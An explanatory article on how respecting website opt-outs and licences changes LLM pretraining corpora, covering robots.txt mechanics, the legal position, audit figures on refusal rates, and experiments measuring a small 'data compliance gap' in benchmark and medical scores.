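# How removing opted-out and unlicensed text from training data changes what language models know and how safely they behave

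## How consent and licences decide what a model is trained on

A language model is a computer program that learns to write by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its pretraining corpus is the large body of text it first learns from. Most of that text comes from the public web, where nearly every page has an owner, such as a newspaper, a journal or a blogger. Since about 2023, a growing number of owners have refused to let AI developers train on their pages. Some developers leave the refused text out. A few go further and train only on text under an open licence, which lets anybody reuse the work for any purpose. Both groups choose their documents before training begins, so the choice affects everything the model can learn from them.

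### From a web page to a trained model

Collecting training text starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of what it finds. The large AI companies run their own crawlers. Many other developers rely on Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of web pages goes back to 2008. These developers then strip out menus and page code, discard duplicates, and drop pages that look like spam or that a scoring program rates as poor. FineWeb-Edu, for example, is the part of Common Crawl that such a program scored as educational. Another program splits the remaining text into tokens.

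Training comes in stages. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the corpus a little better after each batch of text. In the cooldown, the last phase of pretraining, developers make these adjustments smaller by lowering the learning rate, and they often add selected material such as textbooks or medical papers. In post-training, they teach the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. A document can enter at any of these stages, so a developer who wants to exclude a newspaper has to keep it out of all of them. Deleting a document after the model has trained on it doesn't change the parameters. The developer must then train again or try "unlearning", which covers methods for suppressing particular material in a finished model.

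### Three rules for choosing documents

Most websites state no preference about AI. In a September 2026 sample of 668,523 sites, about 13 per cent had explicit rules for AI crawlers, according to *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a reference page for site owners from specification.website. The effect of a consent rule therefore depends heavily on how it treats sites that state no preference. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for these preferences. The draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), gives each use of a page one of three values, "allowed", "disallowed" or "unknown", and sets no default for uses marked "unknown".

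An opt-out filter treats unknown as yes. It removes documents from sites that refuse AI crawlers and keeps everything else.

An open-licence filter treats unknown as no. It keeps only text under an open licence or in the public domain, where copyright has expired or never applied. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes something down, so a page with no licence notice is a page with all rights reserved. Developers usually build such a corpus from sources whose status they know, such as old books, government publications and Wikipedia, and may add web pages that carry a recognisable licence. Code has its own version of the rule: DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for writing programs, left out code from the site GitHub according to its licence, as Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*

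A hazard filter removes documents because their content is dangerous, regardless of who owns them or whether the owner has stated a preference. Typically, a list of terms selects candidates, such as documents on enhancing pathogens, and a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) determines which to drop.

Three invented pages show how much the rules differ. The first is an article about a city budget, from a newspaper that blocks AI crawlers and reserves all rights. The second is an open-access virology paper on mutations that help a virus infect human cells. Its journal does not block AI crawlers and publishes under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which permits any reuse with credit. The third is a personal blog about growing tomatoes, whose author has never thought about crawlers or licences.

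| Page | Opt-out filter | Open-licence filter | Hazard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | Removes it: the site refuses | Removes it: all rights reserved | Keeps it |
| Virology paper | Keeps it: no refusal | Keeps it: open licence | Probably removes it |
| Personal blog | Keeps it: no refusal | Removes it: no licence | Keeps it |

Small changes to crawler settings or licences would alter some of these results. If the journal's publisher started to block AI crawlers, the opt-out filter would remove the virology paper, but the open-licence filter would still keep it. Some "open access" papers are only free to read, or have licences that ban commercial use, and the open-licence filter would drop the virology paper if it were one of these. None of these changes would affect the hazard filter. As things stand, both consent rules keep the one document of the three that might help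 somebody do harm, so a developer who wants to remove that material has to look for it separately.

### How to read a robots.txt file

An opt-out filter needs refusals in a form that a program can process, and it usually takes them from robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated crawlers what they may fetch. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994. The current standard is Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, which the IETF published in 2022. A short file might look like this:

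```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines name the crawlers that the rules below them cover. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl. `Disallow: /` covers every address on the site, since every path begins with a slash. `Allow: /press/` reopens one folder, because the longest matching path overrides shorter ones. The next `User-agent` line starts a new group of rules, and its asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name elsewhere. `Disallow: /drafts/` keeps those crawlers out of the drafts folder and leaves the rest of the site open to them.

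This file lets Anthropic's training crawler, ClaudeBot, fetch everything except the drafts, even though the site's owner may have wanted to refuse AI training in general. ClaudeBot has no group of its own, so it falls under the asterisk. A full refusal there would stop ClaudeBot but also shut out search engines, which few publishers would accept. Publishers therefore keep lists of names, which grow because companies use separate names for separate purposes. OpenAI's search crawler, for example, is OAI-SearchBot. Google also has a name, Google-Extended, that belongs to no crawler. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a token that publishers use to tell Google whether it may train its Gemini models on pages that its ordinary crawlers collect.

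Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Koster and colleagues write that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they advise anyone who needs real protection to use passwords or something similar. Cui, Zha and colleagues (2025) record that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all said their bots follow the file. A scraper that hides its identity can still ignore it.

Even a crawler that follows robots.txt will miss some refusals. Whoever runs the site controls the file, so a novelist who posts stories on someone else's platform cannot edit it. Publishers also state their wishes in terms of service, according to a workshop report that the RFC Editor published in April 2026, and a filter that checks only robots.txt will not find them there. The rules in robots.txt apply to addresses, so an article that a second site republishes stays available at the second address. Fan and colleagues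 found republished *New York Times* material in their corpus after they had filtered it. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a guide from a news industry standards body, lists labels that are embedded in an image file and stay with it when it is copied. These labels give photographers a partial remedy, but ordinary web text has no equivalent.

### Refusals that come after the crawl

Common Crawl respects refusals, but only those in force when it crawls a page, as Fan and colleagues explain. Suppose a newspaper published an article in 2016 and Common Crawl saved it that year. In 2023 the newspaper blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in its robots.txt file. CCBot then stops crawling the site, but the 2016 copy remains in the archive, and a developer who downloads the archive in 2026 gets the article.

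The gap matters because most refusals are recent. Fan and colleagues traced the history of robots.txt on the twenty sites that lost the most documents to their filter. The earliest blocks, in 2021, were on ByteDance's crawler. Blocks on OpenAI's crawler began in mid-2023, and blocks on other large companies' crawlers followed by mid-2024. Nearly all the text archived before those dates was collected when site owners had no reason to object or no crawler name to block.

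Some developers therefore apply refusals retroactively. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models built in Switzerland, describes how the developers fetched the January 2025 version of each site's robots.txt and looked for rules about AI training. Where a rule blocked some content, they deleted that content from every year of their data, from 2013 to 2024. Fan and colleagues filtered FineWeb-Edu in the same way, using refusals from the same month, which removed 8 per cent of its tokens. They call the original corpus non-compliant and the filtered one compliant.

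Applying opt-outs retroactively also involves a cut-off date, and a site that refused in February 2025 was a month too late for both projects. The Apertus developers kept text from sites whose robots.txt they could not obtain. This favours the developer, because a person whose website went offline in 2019 has no file in which to refuse. The opposite error can occur when a domain changes hands, because the new owner's refusal then removes text that an earlier owner was happy to share.

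### Why an open licence is not consent to AI training

An open licence is an author's advance written permission, under copyright law, for anyone to reuse a work. It doesn't necessarily mean that the author consents to AI training. Many authors chose their licences ten or fifteen years ago with readers, teachers and translators in mind, and nobody asked them about generative models. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so an author can stop offering a work under the licence, but people who already have a copy keep their rights. The open-licence filter would keep the virology paper from the table even if its author strongly objected to AI training.

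Most open licences also require anyone who reuses a work to name its author, but a model trained on millions of documents does not attach authors' names to the sentences it produces. Whether this requirement applies to training depends on the law, because a licence's conditions bind only where copyright law requires permission. Public-domain text needs no licence, but most of its authors are dead and so cannot consent to its use in training.

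Consent can exist without a licence. A blogger might be happy for a model to train on their posts but never have written a licence notice. A newspaper can block every crawler and still sell its archive to one developer, and Keller and Thomson expect such an agreement to override the machine-readable opt-out. A model may therefore be lawfully trained on text from a site that opts out of AI training in its robots.txt file.

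### The legal position

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Article 3 gives research organisations a separate exception that rightsholders cannot override. Since August 2025 the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations, and to publish a summary of their training content. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that a voluntary code of practice adds detail to these rules, and that its signatories, including most of the largest American and European model companies,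 commit to follow machine-readable preferences. The United States has no equivalent opt-out. Whether training without permission is lawful there depends on whether it counts as fair use, a doctrine that excuses some unauthorised copying and that courts apply case by case. Fan and colleagues called the question open in April 2025. Two months later, in suits brought by book authors, two federal judges in California sided with Anthropic and Meta on training, but for different reasons. One found Anthropic's training fair but did not excuse its library of pirated books. The other ruled for Meta on a limited evidentiary record and warned that training without permission would often be unlawful. Trial-court rulings do not bind other judges, and the question remains unsettled in late 2026.

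### The shared signal of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a single signal that lets a site refuse AI training by all participating companies at once. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the specification and submitted it to the IETF the same day. A publisher who wants to refuse adds two lines to robots.txt:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
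Disallow: /
```

The first line looks like a crawler's name, but it identifies a use of the text. According to specification.website, the group only expresses a preference about what happens to the text after a page is fetched, and doesn't stop anyone from fetching it. A publisher can therefore refuse training and stay in search results. A blanket refusal under the asterisk does not count, so a site that has long turned away all crawlers that way has expressed no preference through the new signal.

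Kelley took the meaning of "AI training" from the IETF vocabulary, where Keller and Thomson define it as using a work to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model. That definition covers pretraining, cooldown and post-training. It excludes training models that only do non-generative work, such as ranking or classifying, and it excludes a chatbot looking up a page while it composes an answer. Google plans to go further, according to its announcement, quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*. It will treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, which also governs whether Gemini's apps may draw on a page for their answers. If a site has an explicit rule for Google-Extended, that rule takes precedence.

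The signal is not yet in force anywhere. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives a timetable in which Microsoft will honour it from 1 February 2027, as it crawls pages. The timetable has no date for removing copies Microsoft already holds. Publishers who rely on the company's older opt-out tags must set new preferences by 1 March 2027 or lose their restrictions. Google's announcement mentions 2027, and a note in its documentation narrows this to early 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* gives only "the coming months". Kelley wrote that Anthropic had started to build support but gave no date.

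OpenAI calls its support a "voluntary effort", and on the same day it published a separate post titled *Fair use benefits everyone*. The IETF has not endorsed the signal. Kelley's text is an individual draft, and Cooper notes that anyone can submit one and that people submit more than a thousand a year. She expects adoption by the largest companies to matter more than formal status, which seems right, at least for new crawls by those four. The signal could also carry legal weight in the EU if courts accept it as a machine-readable reservation. Cooper's main complaint is that Google and Microsoft, which together hold almost the whole web search market, passed up the chance to let sites say just as simply that they welcome search but not training.

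The signal does not block fetching, so an archive crawler may go on collecting pages that carry it. A filter that checks only for crawler names will let those pages through, so developers who work from archives now need to check for the signal too if they want to honour it. The signal also makes refusal much easier, because publishers can replace a list they had to maintain by hand with two lines. If many more sites refuse as a result, opt-out filters will remove more text than they did with the refusals of January 2025.

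## What opt-out filters remove from a corpus and what they leave

The best-documented opt-out filter removed 8 per cent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu. The sites that lost the most documents publish news, science and health information.

### Filtering FineWeb-Edu step by step

The filter searches robots.txt for names on a list. Fan and colleagues listed the AI crawlers and control tokens of eleven organisations: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Apple, ByteDance, Huawei, Cohere, Diffbot, the Allen Institute for AI and Common Crawl. They also included the asterisk, which stands for every crawler the file does not name. A site that uses it to block all other crawlers therefore counts as refusing AI training, even if its owner only wanted to limit traffic.

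The next step is to collect the robots.txt files. *Apertus*, which used the same list, ranked websites by how much text each contributes to FineWeb, the larger English collection behind FineWeb-Edu, and to FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages. It took the top million sites from each ranking and downloaded every robots.txt file still reachable in January 2025. It did not check lower-ranked sites, so their text stayed in.

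The filter then checks the rules of the site each document came from and deletes the document if those rules block any listed crawler. If a newspaper blocks only ByteDance's crawler, for example, the filter also removes its articles from a Swiss university's corpus. According to the *Apertus* appendix on opt-outs, this reduced FineWeb-Edu from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) again apply opt-outs retroactively in *Apertus 1.5*.

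*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a filter that also drops every site without a robots.txt file, which *Apertus* would keep. But the Lucie filter checks only for blocks on CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, as of July 2024, so it keeps sites that block OpenAI but not Common Crawl.

### Which sites lose the most

Fan and colleagues ranked sites by the number of documents each lost. The top twenty are mostly news and media, science and technology, and health and medical sites. They also counted tokens for sites further down the ranking. Nine medical sites in the top fifty, including WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central, account for about 10 billion tokens. Ten news sites, including the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*, account for about 1 billion, and six mathematics and science sites account for 1.4 billion. FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages, which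 probably favours health explainers over news reports, so a crawl without that selection might well lose more news than medicine.

BioMed Central, for example, is an open-access publisher, and most of its journals use licences that permit any reuse. The opt-out filter still removes its text because the publisher blocks at least one listed crawler.

Fan and colleagues used WebOrganizer, which labels each document by topic and format, to see how the corpus as a whole had changed. The mix of topics and formats changed little. News articles and science and technology each lost a little of their share, and personal blogs gained some.

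Blogs gain share mostly because the filter removes other documents. Suppose that 10 of every 100 documents are blog posts, and that the filter removes 8 documents, none of them blog posts. Blog posts then make up 10 of the remaining 92, or 10.9 per cent, so the writing of bloggers who have never used a robots.txt file has slightly more weight in the model's training than before.

The opt-out filter also left plenty of news in the corpus. Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, whether or not the publishers had opted out, and it lost about another 4 per cent of its tokens.

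### Why estimates range from 5 to 45 per cent

The loss would have been much smaller two years earlier. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training corpora derived from Common Crawl. They used monthly archived copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a token as restricted if its site completely barred the crawlers of at least one of seven organisations: five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. About 1 per cent of tokens in the three corpora were restricted in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 per cent were by April 2024.

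OpenAI made it possible to block GPTBot in August 2023. According to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), 58 to 60 per cent of 93 heavily cited sites that block it today had added the block within 120 days.

The three figures often quoted from *Consent in Crisis*, 5 per cent, 28 per cent and 45 per cent, all describe C4 in the spring of 2024 but measure different things.

Sites with a full refusal in robots.txt account for 5 per cent of all C4 tokens. C4 draws on almost 16 million domains, most of them small sites belonging to organisations, businesses and individuals, who rarely write rules for AI crawlers.

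The 28 per cent figure comes from applying the same robots.txt test to a much smaller group, the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens. Across the three corpora, about half of these large sources are news sites or periodicals, and they carry far more advertising and paywalls than the rest of the web. Their owners have more to lose from a chatbot that answers readers' questions, and more staff to edit a robots.txt file.

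The 45 per cent figure again covers the whole corpus, but it is based on terms of service instead of robots.txt. Longpre and colleagues counted tokens from sites whose terms rule out crawling or AI use. Many of those terms ban automated collection in general, and terms that mention generative AI only became widespread in 2024. The figure is also rough because they extrapolated it from a sample, and a table in the paper gives it as 43 per cent, plus or minus 15 points.

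An opt-out filter that reads only robots.txt removes the 5 per cent of text restricted there and leaves in the rest of the 45 per cent. Among C4's largest sources, about 35 per cent of tokens came from sites whose terms prohibited crawling but whose robots.txt had no matching restriction, so the filter keeps them. Some of these site owners would surely object to AI training, while others probably copied a standard clause against scrapers years ago and have not reconsidered it since.

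Longpre and colleagues found that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens were restricted and forecast that another 2 to 4 per cent would be by April 2025, for a total of 7 to 11 per cent. The 8 per cent that Fan and colleagues removed is within that range, but the results agree only loosely because FineWeb-Edu is a different corpus and the two teams used different lists of crawlers. Longpre and colleagues also expected compliant corpora to drift away from news, forums and social media. In January 2025, the drift away from news was slight.

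### Losses by crawler and by language

The choice of crawler names matters because site owners block some AI companies more than others. Longpre and colleagues found that in C4's largest sources, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9 per cent of tokens, compared with 13.3 per cent for Anthropic, 9.8 per cent for Google and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Appendix B of *Apertus* gives similar counts for the documents its filter removed, which the table below converts to percentages. A document can appear in several rows because many sites block several crawlers.

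| Name in robots.txt | Share of removed English documents | Share of removed documents in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 82% | 75% |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | 64% | 50% |
| Google-Extended | 52% | 38% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 44% | 33% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 37% | 34% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 18% | 9% |
| PanguBot (Huawei) | 2% | 4% |

The underlying counts cover about 2.2 million English documents and half a million others. That is far too few to account for the trillions of tokens lost, so only the proportions are informative.

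A developer that obeyed only the rules addressed to its own crawler would remove much less text than one that obeyed the rules for every crawler on the list. On these figures, Huawei would delete 2 per cent of the English documents and Meta 18 per cent. Longpre and colleagues suggest that site administrators often don't know about the less prominent crawlers or can't keep their files up to date, so Huawei's low rate is weak evidence that publishers object to it less. Some administrators also get the names wrong. In the same audit, 4.5 per cent of websites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says it does not use, but did not block ClaudeBot. Neither name is on the list that Fan and colleagues used, so their filter would keep such a site unless the site also blocked a listed crawler.

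English loses a larger share of its text than other languages. Filtering cut FineWeb-2 from 47 trillion tokens to 45 trillion, or about 4 per cent, which is half the English rate. Most of the removed text was in widely used European languages.

Part of the difference may come from the procedure. The developers checked a million sites for English and a million for everything else, but the second million had to cover more than 1,800 languages and almost ten times as many tokens. More of the non-English text therefore probably came from unchecked sites, so the true refusal rate outside English could be higher than 4 per cent.

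### How many sites refuse in 2026

Counts from late 2026 vary even more than the earlier ones, mainly because popular sites block AI crawlers far more often than ordinary sites do. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular sites as of 25 November. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt it could read, 16.8 per cent blocked GPTBot and 17.8 per cent blocked CCBot. AnswerIndex first published a GPTBot figure of 25.2 per cent, then corrected it because it had counted sites that refused to serve their robots.txt as blocking every crawler. Startups, which generally want chatbots to know about them, block less often. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that only 18 of 569 startup websites blocked any AI training crawler.

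In the largest of these counts, *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million reachable sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in October. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Lawenda did not count blanket bans on all crawlers, which the FineWeb-Edu filter does. Including them would raise the range to between 1.19 and 4.03 per cent. Popular sites opted out much more often here too. Of the 131 German sites in the world's top 10,000, 31 per cent did so.

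In two of these countries, most refusals were not decisions by individual site owners. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, appears to have added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files between August and September 2026. Shop owners can change the setting, but about 60 per cent of the Czech shops carry the refusal, a result Lawenda calls "delegated consent". That template accounts for 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs, and without it the national rate would fall to 0.84 per cent. Where owners had to switch on a refusal themselves, it appeared on at most 2.1 per cent of a provider's sites.

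Shoptet's line also shows how quickly a filter can go out of date. It reads `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`, a format that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, and it names no crawler. A developer who reused the January 2025 list today would miss it. Lines of this type make up 81 per cent of Czech opt-outs and 75 per cent of Slovak ones.

Lawenda also found that researchers who take their list of sites from Common Crawl will undercount opt-outs, because sites that block CCBot rarely appear in Common Crawl's recent crawls. In a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, 4.30 per cent of sites opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent of those that Common Crawl had listed.

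These site counts don't directly measure lost tokens, because one large news archive can hold more text than thousands of small shops. In the 2024 audit, 3.4 per cent of randomly chosen domains had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 26.5 per cent of the largest sources. Excluding the Czech shops may therefore remove little text from a corpus, but it could lose a lot if a few big publishers decided to opt out.

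### Copies that survive the filter

Fan and colleagues tested their filter by searching for text from three sites that it should have removed: nytimes.com, the medical news site medicalxpress.com, and stackexchange.com, a network of question-and-answer forums. They looked for matching 50-grams, which are sequences of fifty words or tokens (they do not specify which). Either way, a match is a few sentences long and very unlikely to be a coincidence.

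Filtering made the matches rarer, but most remained. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper. The last column is an estimate that allows for the smaller size of the compliant corpus.

| Text from | Documents with a match, before filtering | Documents with a match, after filtering | Matching documents that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| nytimes.com | 0.354% | 0.267% | about 69% |
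| medicalxpress.com | 0.702% | 0.637% | about 83% |
| stackexchange.com | 0.539% | 0.348% | about 59% |

A hypothetical corpus of one million documents shows where the 69 per cent comes from. Before filtering, 0.354 per cent of the documents, or 3,540, share a passage with the *New York Times*. If the filter removes 8 per cent of documents, the same as the share of tokens it removes, 920,000 remain. Of these, 0.267 per cent, or about 2,456, share a passage with the newspaper, which is 69 per cent of the original 3,540. Dividing 0.267 by 0.354 would give 75 per cent, because it ignores the drop in the total number of documents.

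A blog post that quotes one paragraph counts as a match, just as a full copy does, so the 69 per cent figure does not mean that 69 per cent of the newspaper's articles escaped removal. Fan and colleagues read some of the surviving matches, and their findings differed between the three sites.

Many of the *New York Times* matches were republished articles or long quotations. One was a report, republished on a personal website, about a quantum computing laboratory set up by Google and a NASA-linked body. Another was part of an opinion piece on conservation, quoted by the entertainment site UNILAD. The newspaper had opted out, but these copies of its text stayed in the corpus.

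Medical Xpress opted out, but it was often not the original source of the text. For example, it republished a Stanford University press release about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, which also appeared on an Australian health education site. It also carried an Associated Press story about an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, which another news site ran too. Stanford presumably wanted its press release to spread, so keeping the Australian site's copy in the corpus does not obviously go against anyone's wishes.

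Most of the Stack Exchange matches were passages that users had quoted from elsewhere. They included the computer scientist Donald Knuth's explanation of why his books use machine language, which is also on his Stanford page, and the last stanza of Poe's "The Raven", which is also on Wikiquote. Poe died in 1849, so the poem is in the public domain and a forum's robots.txt does not affect who may use it.

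The filter misses all these copies because it checks only a document's address, not its text. The order of processing can matter too. Suppose a blog with no rule against AI crawlers has reprinted a *Times* article. If a developer removes duplicates first and happens to keep the newspaper's copy instead of the blog's, the opt-out filter will then delete the article altogether.

A developer could go further and delete any document that shares a long passage with a site that has opted out. This would remove the reprinted *Times* articles, but also Knuth's own page, the Stanford press release and "The Raven". Fan and colleagues conclude that following the rules for each web address is still the most practical approach.

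## How much ability is lost when opt-outs are respected

Removing 8 per cent of a model's training corpus does not necessarily reduce its ability, because copies of the deleted articles often survive elsewhere and other sites cover many of the same subjects. To measure any loss, researchers have to train one model with the opted-out text and another without it, then compare their scores. Fan and colleagues did this with small models and found almost no loss of general ability but some signs of a loss in medicine.

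### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call this cost the data compliance gap. For any given test:

```
data compliance gap = score of non-compliant model − score of compliant model
```

The non-compliant model trains on the unfiltered corpus and the compliant model on the filtered one. The gap is the non-compliant model's score minus the compliant model's, so a positive gap means that respecting opt-outs lowered the score. The two models must have the same architecture, number of parameters and number of training tokens, so that only the corpus differs. The gap can vary with the subject of the test, the size of the model and the length of training, so a result from one small model doesn't establish the effect of opt-outs in general.

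Measuring the gap exactly requires training two models from scratch, one with the excluded text and one without. A method that takes less compute is to train a single compliant model almost to the end, then run the cooldown (the last stretch of training) several times from the same point. One cooldown uses only compliant text, and the others add some of the excluded text. This only approximates the gap, because a model that sees medical articles only during the cooldown may learn less from them than one that saw them throughout training. It may also learn more, since developers expect the text in a cooldown to have a large effect.

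### Two models trained from scratch

To measure the loss exactly, Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, about 2 per cent of the available text. Roughly 8 billion of the non-compliant model's tokens came from sites that had opted out, and the compliant model was trained on 8 billion other tokens instead. The experiment therefore shows the effect of replacing opted-out text, but not the effect of losing it when a developer has no other good text to use.

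The table gives the scores on ten standard benchmarks, in per cent. The chance column shows what a model would score by guessing.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chance | Non-compliant | Compliant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | +0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday concepts | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | +0.6 |
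| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | +1.4 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | +0.5 |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | −1.1 |
| HellaSwag | How a passage continues | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | −0.7 |
| Winogrande | What a pronoun refers to | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | −5.3 |
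| **Average** | | | 42.5 | 42.8 | −0.2 |

The compliant model's average score was about a quarter of a point higher, but only because of Winogrande. Without that benchmark, the non-compliant model averages 41.4 and the compliant model 41.1.

Winogrande asks which of two nouns fits a sentence, and there is no obvious reason why leaving WebMD or the BBC out of training should raise a model's score by 5.3 points. Luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain the gain well either, because the usual test set has 1,267 questions, which makes the difference between two models uncertain by about 2 points. The most likely cause is chance in the training itself, since two runs that read different text can differ unpredictably in their strengths. If chance can move one benchmark by five points, it can also produce or hide the gaps of about one point elsewhere in the table.

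CommonsenseQA has the opposite problem, because it is too hard for both models. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and both models scored close to that. OpenBookQA has nearly the same problem. When neither model can do a test, the gap between their scores will be near zero whatever the two corpora contain, and including that test pulls the average gap towards zero.

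### What "close to zero" can mean

Fan and colleagues describe the general gap as close to 0 per cent. If the questions in the ten benchmarks are treated as random samples, the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about half a point, so a gap anywhere between −1.2 and +0.8 points would fit the result. That range should narrow because both models answered the same questions, but chance in training widens it by an unknown amount because there was only one run per corpus. Measuring that effect would require training each model several times, with the text in a different random order each time.

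The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large general loss at this size. It would probably have detected an average loss of three points, but it could easily have missed a loss of half a point.

Developers care about differences that small. The *Apertus* team compared candidate datasets by substituting each one for 30 per cent of the cooldown data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The best candidate, an educational selection of web pages called DCLM-Edu, raised the average on English benchmarks from 45.2 to 46.2, and the team later used it in the final stages of training. Respecting opt-outs could lower scores by about as much as a good choice of dataset raises them, and a comparison with one training run per corpus might not detect the loss.

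### Putting excluded text back in the cooldown

For the measurement that required less compute, Fan and colleagues started from compliant models at two points in training, after 90 billion tokens and after 1.6 trillion. The cooldowns were 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, respectively. They then restored the most heavily filtered news, medical, and mathematics and science sites, one group at a time.

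They added each group in its natural proportion, so the amounts were small. The medical text amounted to only about 0.2 per cent of the compliant corpus. At that rate, the long cooldown contained some 220 million tokens of restored medical text and the short one about 22 million. The news sites supplied about a tenth as much. Together the three groups make up about 3 per cent of what the filter removed, so this experiment did not test most of the excluded text.

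| Test | Tokens in total | Compliant only | News restored | Medicine restored | Maths and science restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| Domain-specific facts | 100 billion | 41.5 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| Domain-specific facts | 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 45.6 |
| Reuters-QA | 100 billion | 52.9 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 52.7 |
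| Reuters-QA | 1.7 trillion | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 65.3 |
| Temporal facts | 100 billion | 53.0 | 54.2 | 54.3 | 52.8 |
| Temporal facts | 1.7 trillion | 52.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| SciQ | 100 billion | 88.4 | 89.4 | 88.8 | 89.0 |
| SciQ | 1.7 trillion | 90.0 | 90.2 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research papers. The domain-specific part of Pinocchio, a collection of factual tests, covers public health and science. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, restoring medical text raised the PubMedQA score by 1.6 points and the domain-specific Pinocchio score by 2.4. After 100 billion tokens, restoring it lowered the PubMedQA score slightly and raised the Pinocchio score by only 0.6 points.

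Restoring news to the training data had no consistent effect on the two tests it should help. It slightly lowered scores on Reuters-QA, which draws on Reuters articles, though Reuters was not among the ten news sites restored. It raised scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points on the temporal test, which asks about facts that changed between versions of Wikipedia articles. Medical text also raised scores on that test by 1.3 points after 100 billion tokens, so the gain from news may not be real. Removing every news site the team could list left general scores almost unchanged.

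Science text added 0.6 points on SciQ, a set of questions drawn from science textbooks, in the shorter run, less than news did, and nothing in the longer one. Fan and colleagues point out that SciQ mostly tests recall, and that models this small cannot be reliably tested on scientific reasoning. These results could therefore miss a gap in mathematics or science.

### How firm the medical gap is

PubMedQA's scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which fits its standard test set of 500 questions. A rise from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent is thus a rise from 307 correct answers to 315. The standard error of a single score is

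```
√(0.614 × 0.386 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points
```

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.1 points, nearly twice the gain. The 95 per cent range runs from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.6.

This calculation is too harsh because it treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. The strength of the evidence depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. If the medical text corrected ten answers and spoiled two, the net gain of eight would be fairly convincing. If it corrected 29 and spoiled 21, the net gain would be the same but could easily be luck. The gain would pass the conventional 5 per cent test of significance only if 12 or fewer answers changed, and that number can't be worked out from the published totals.

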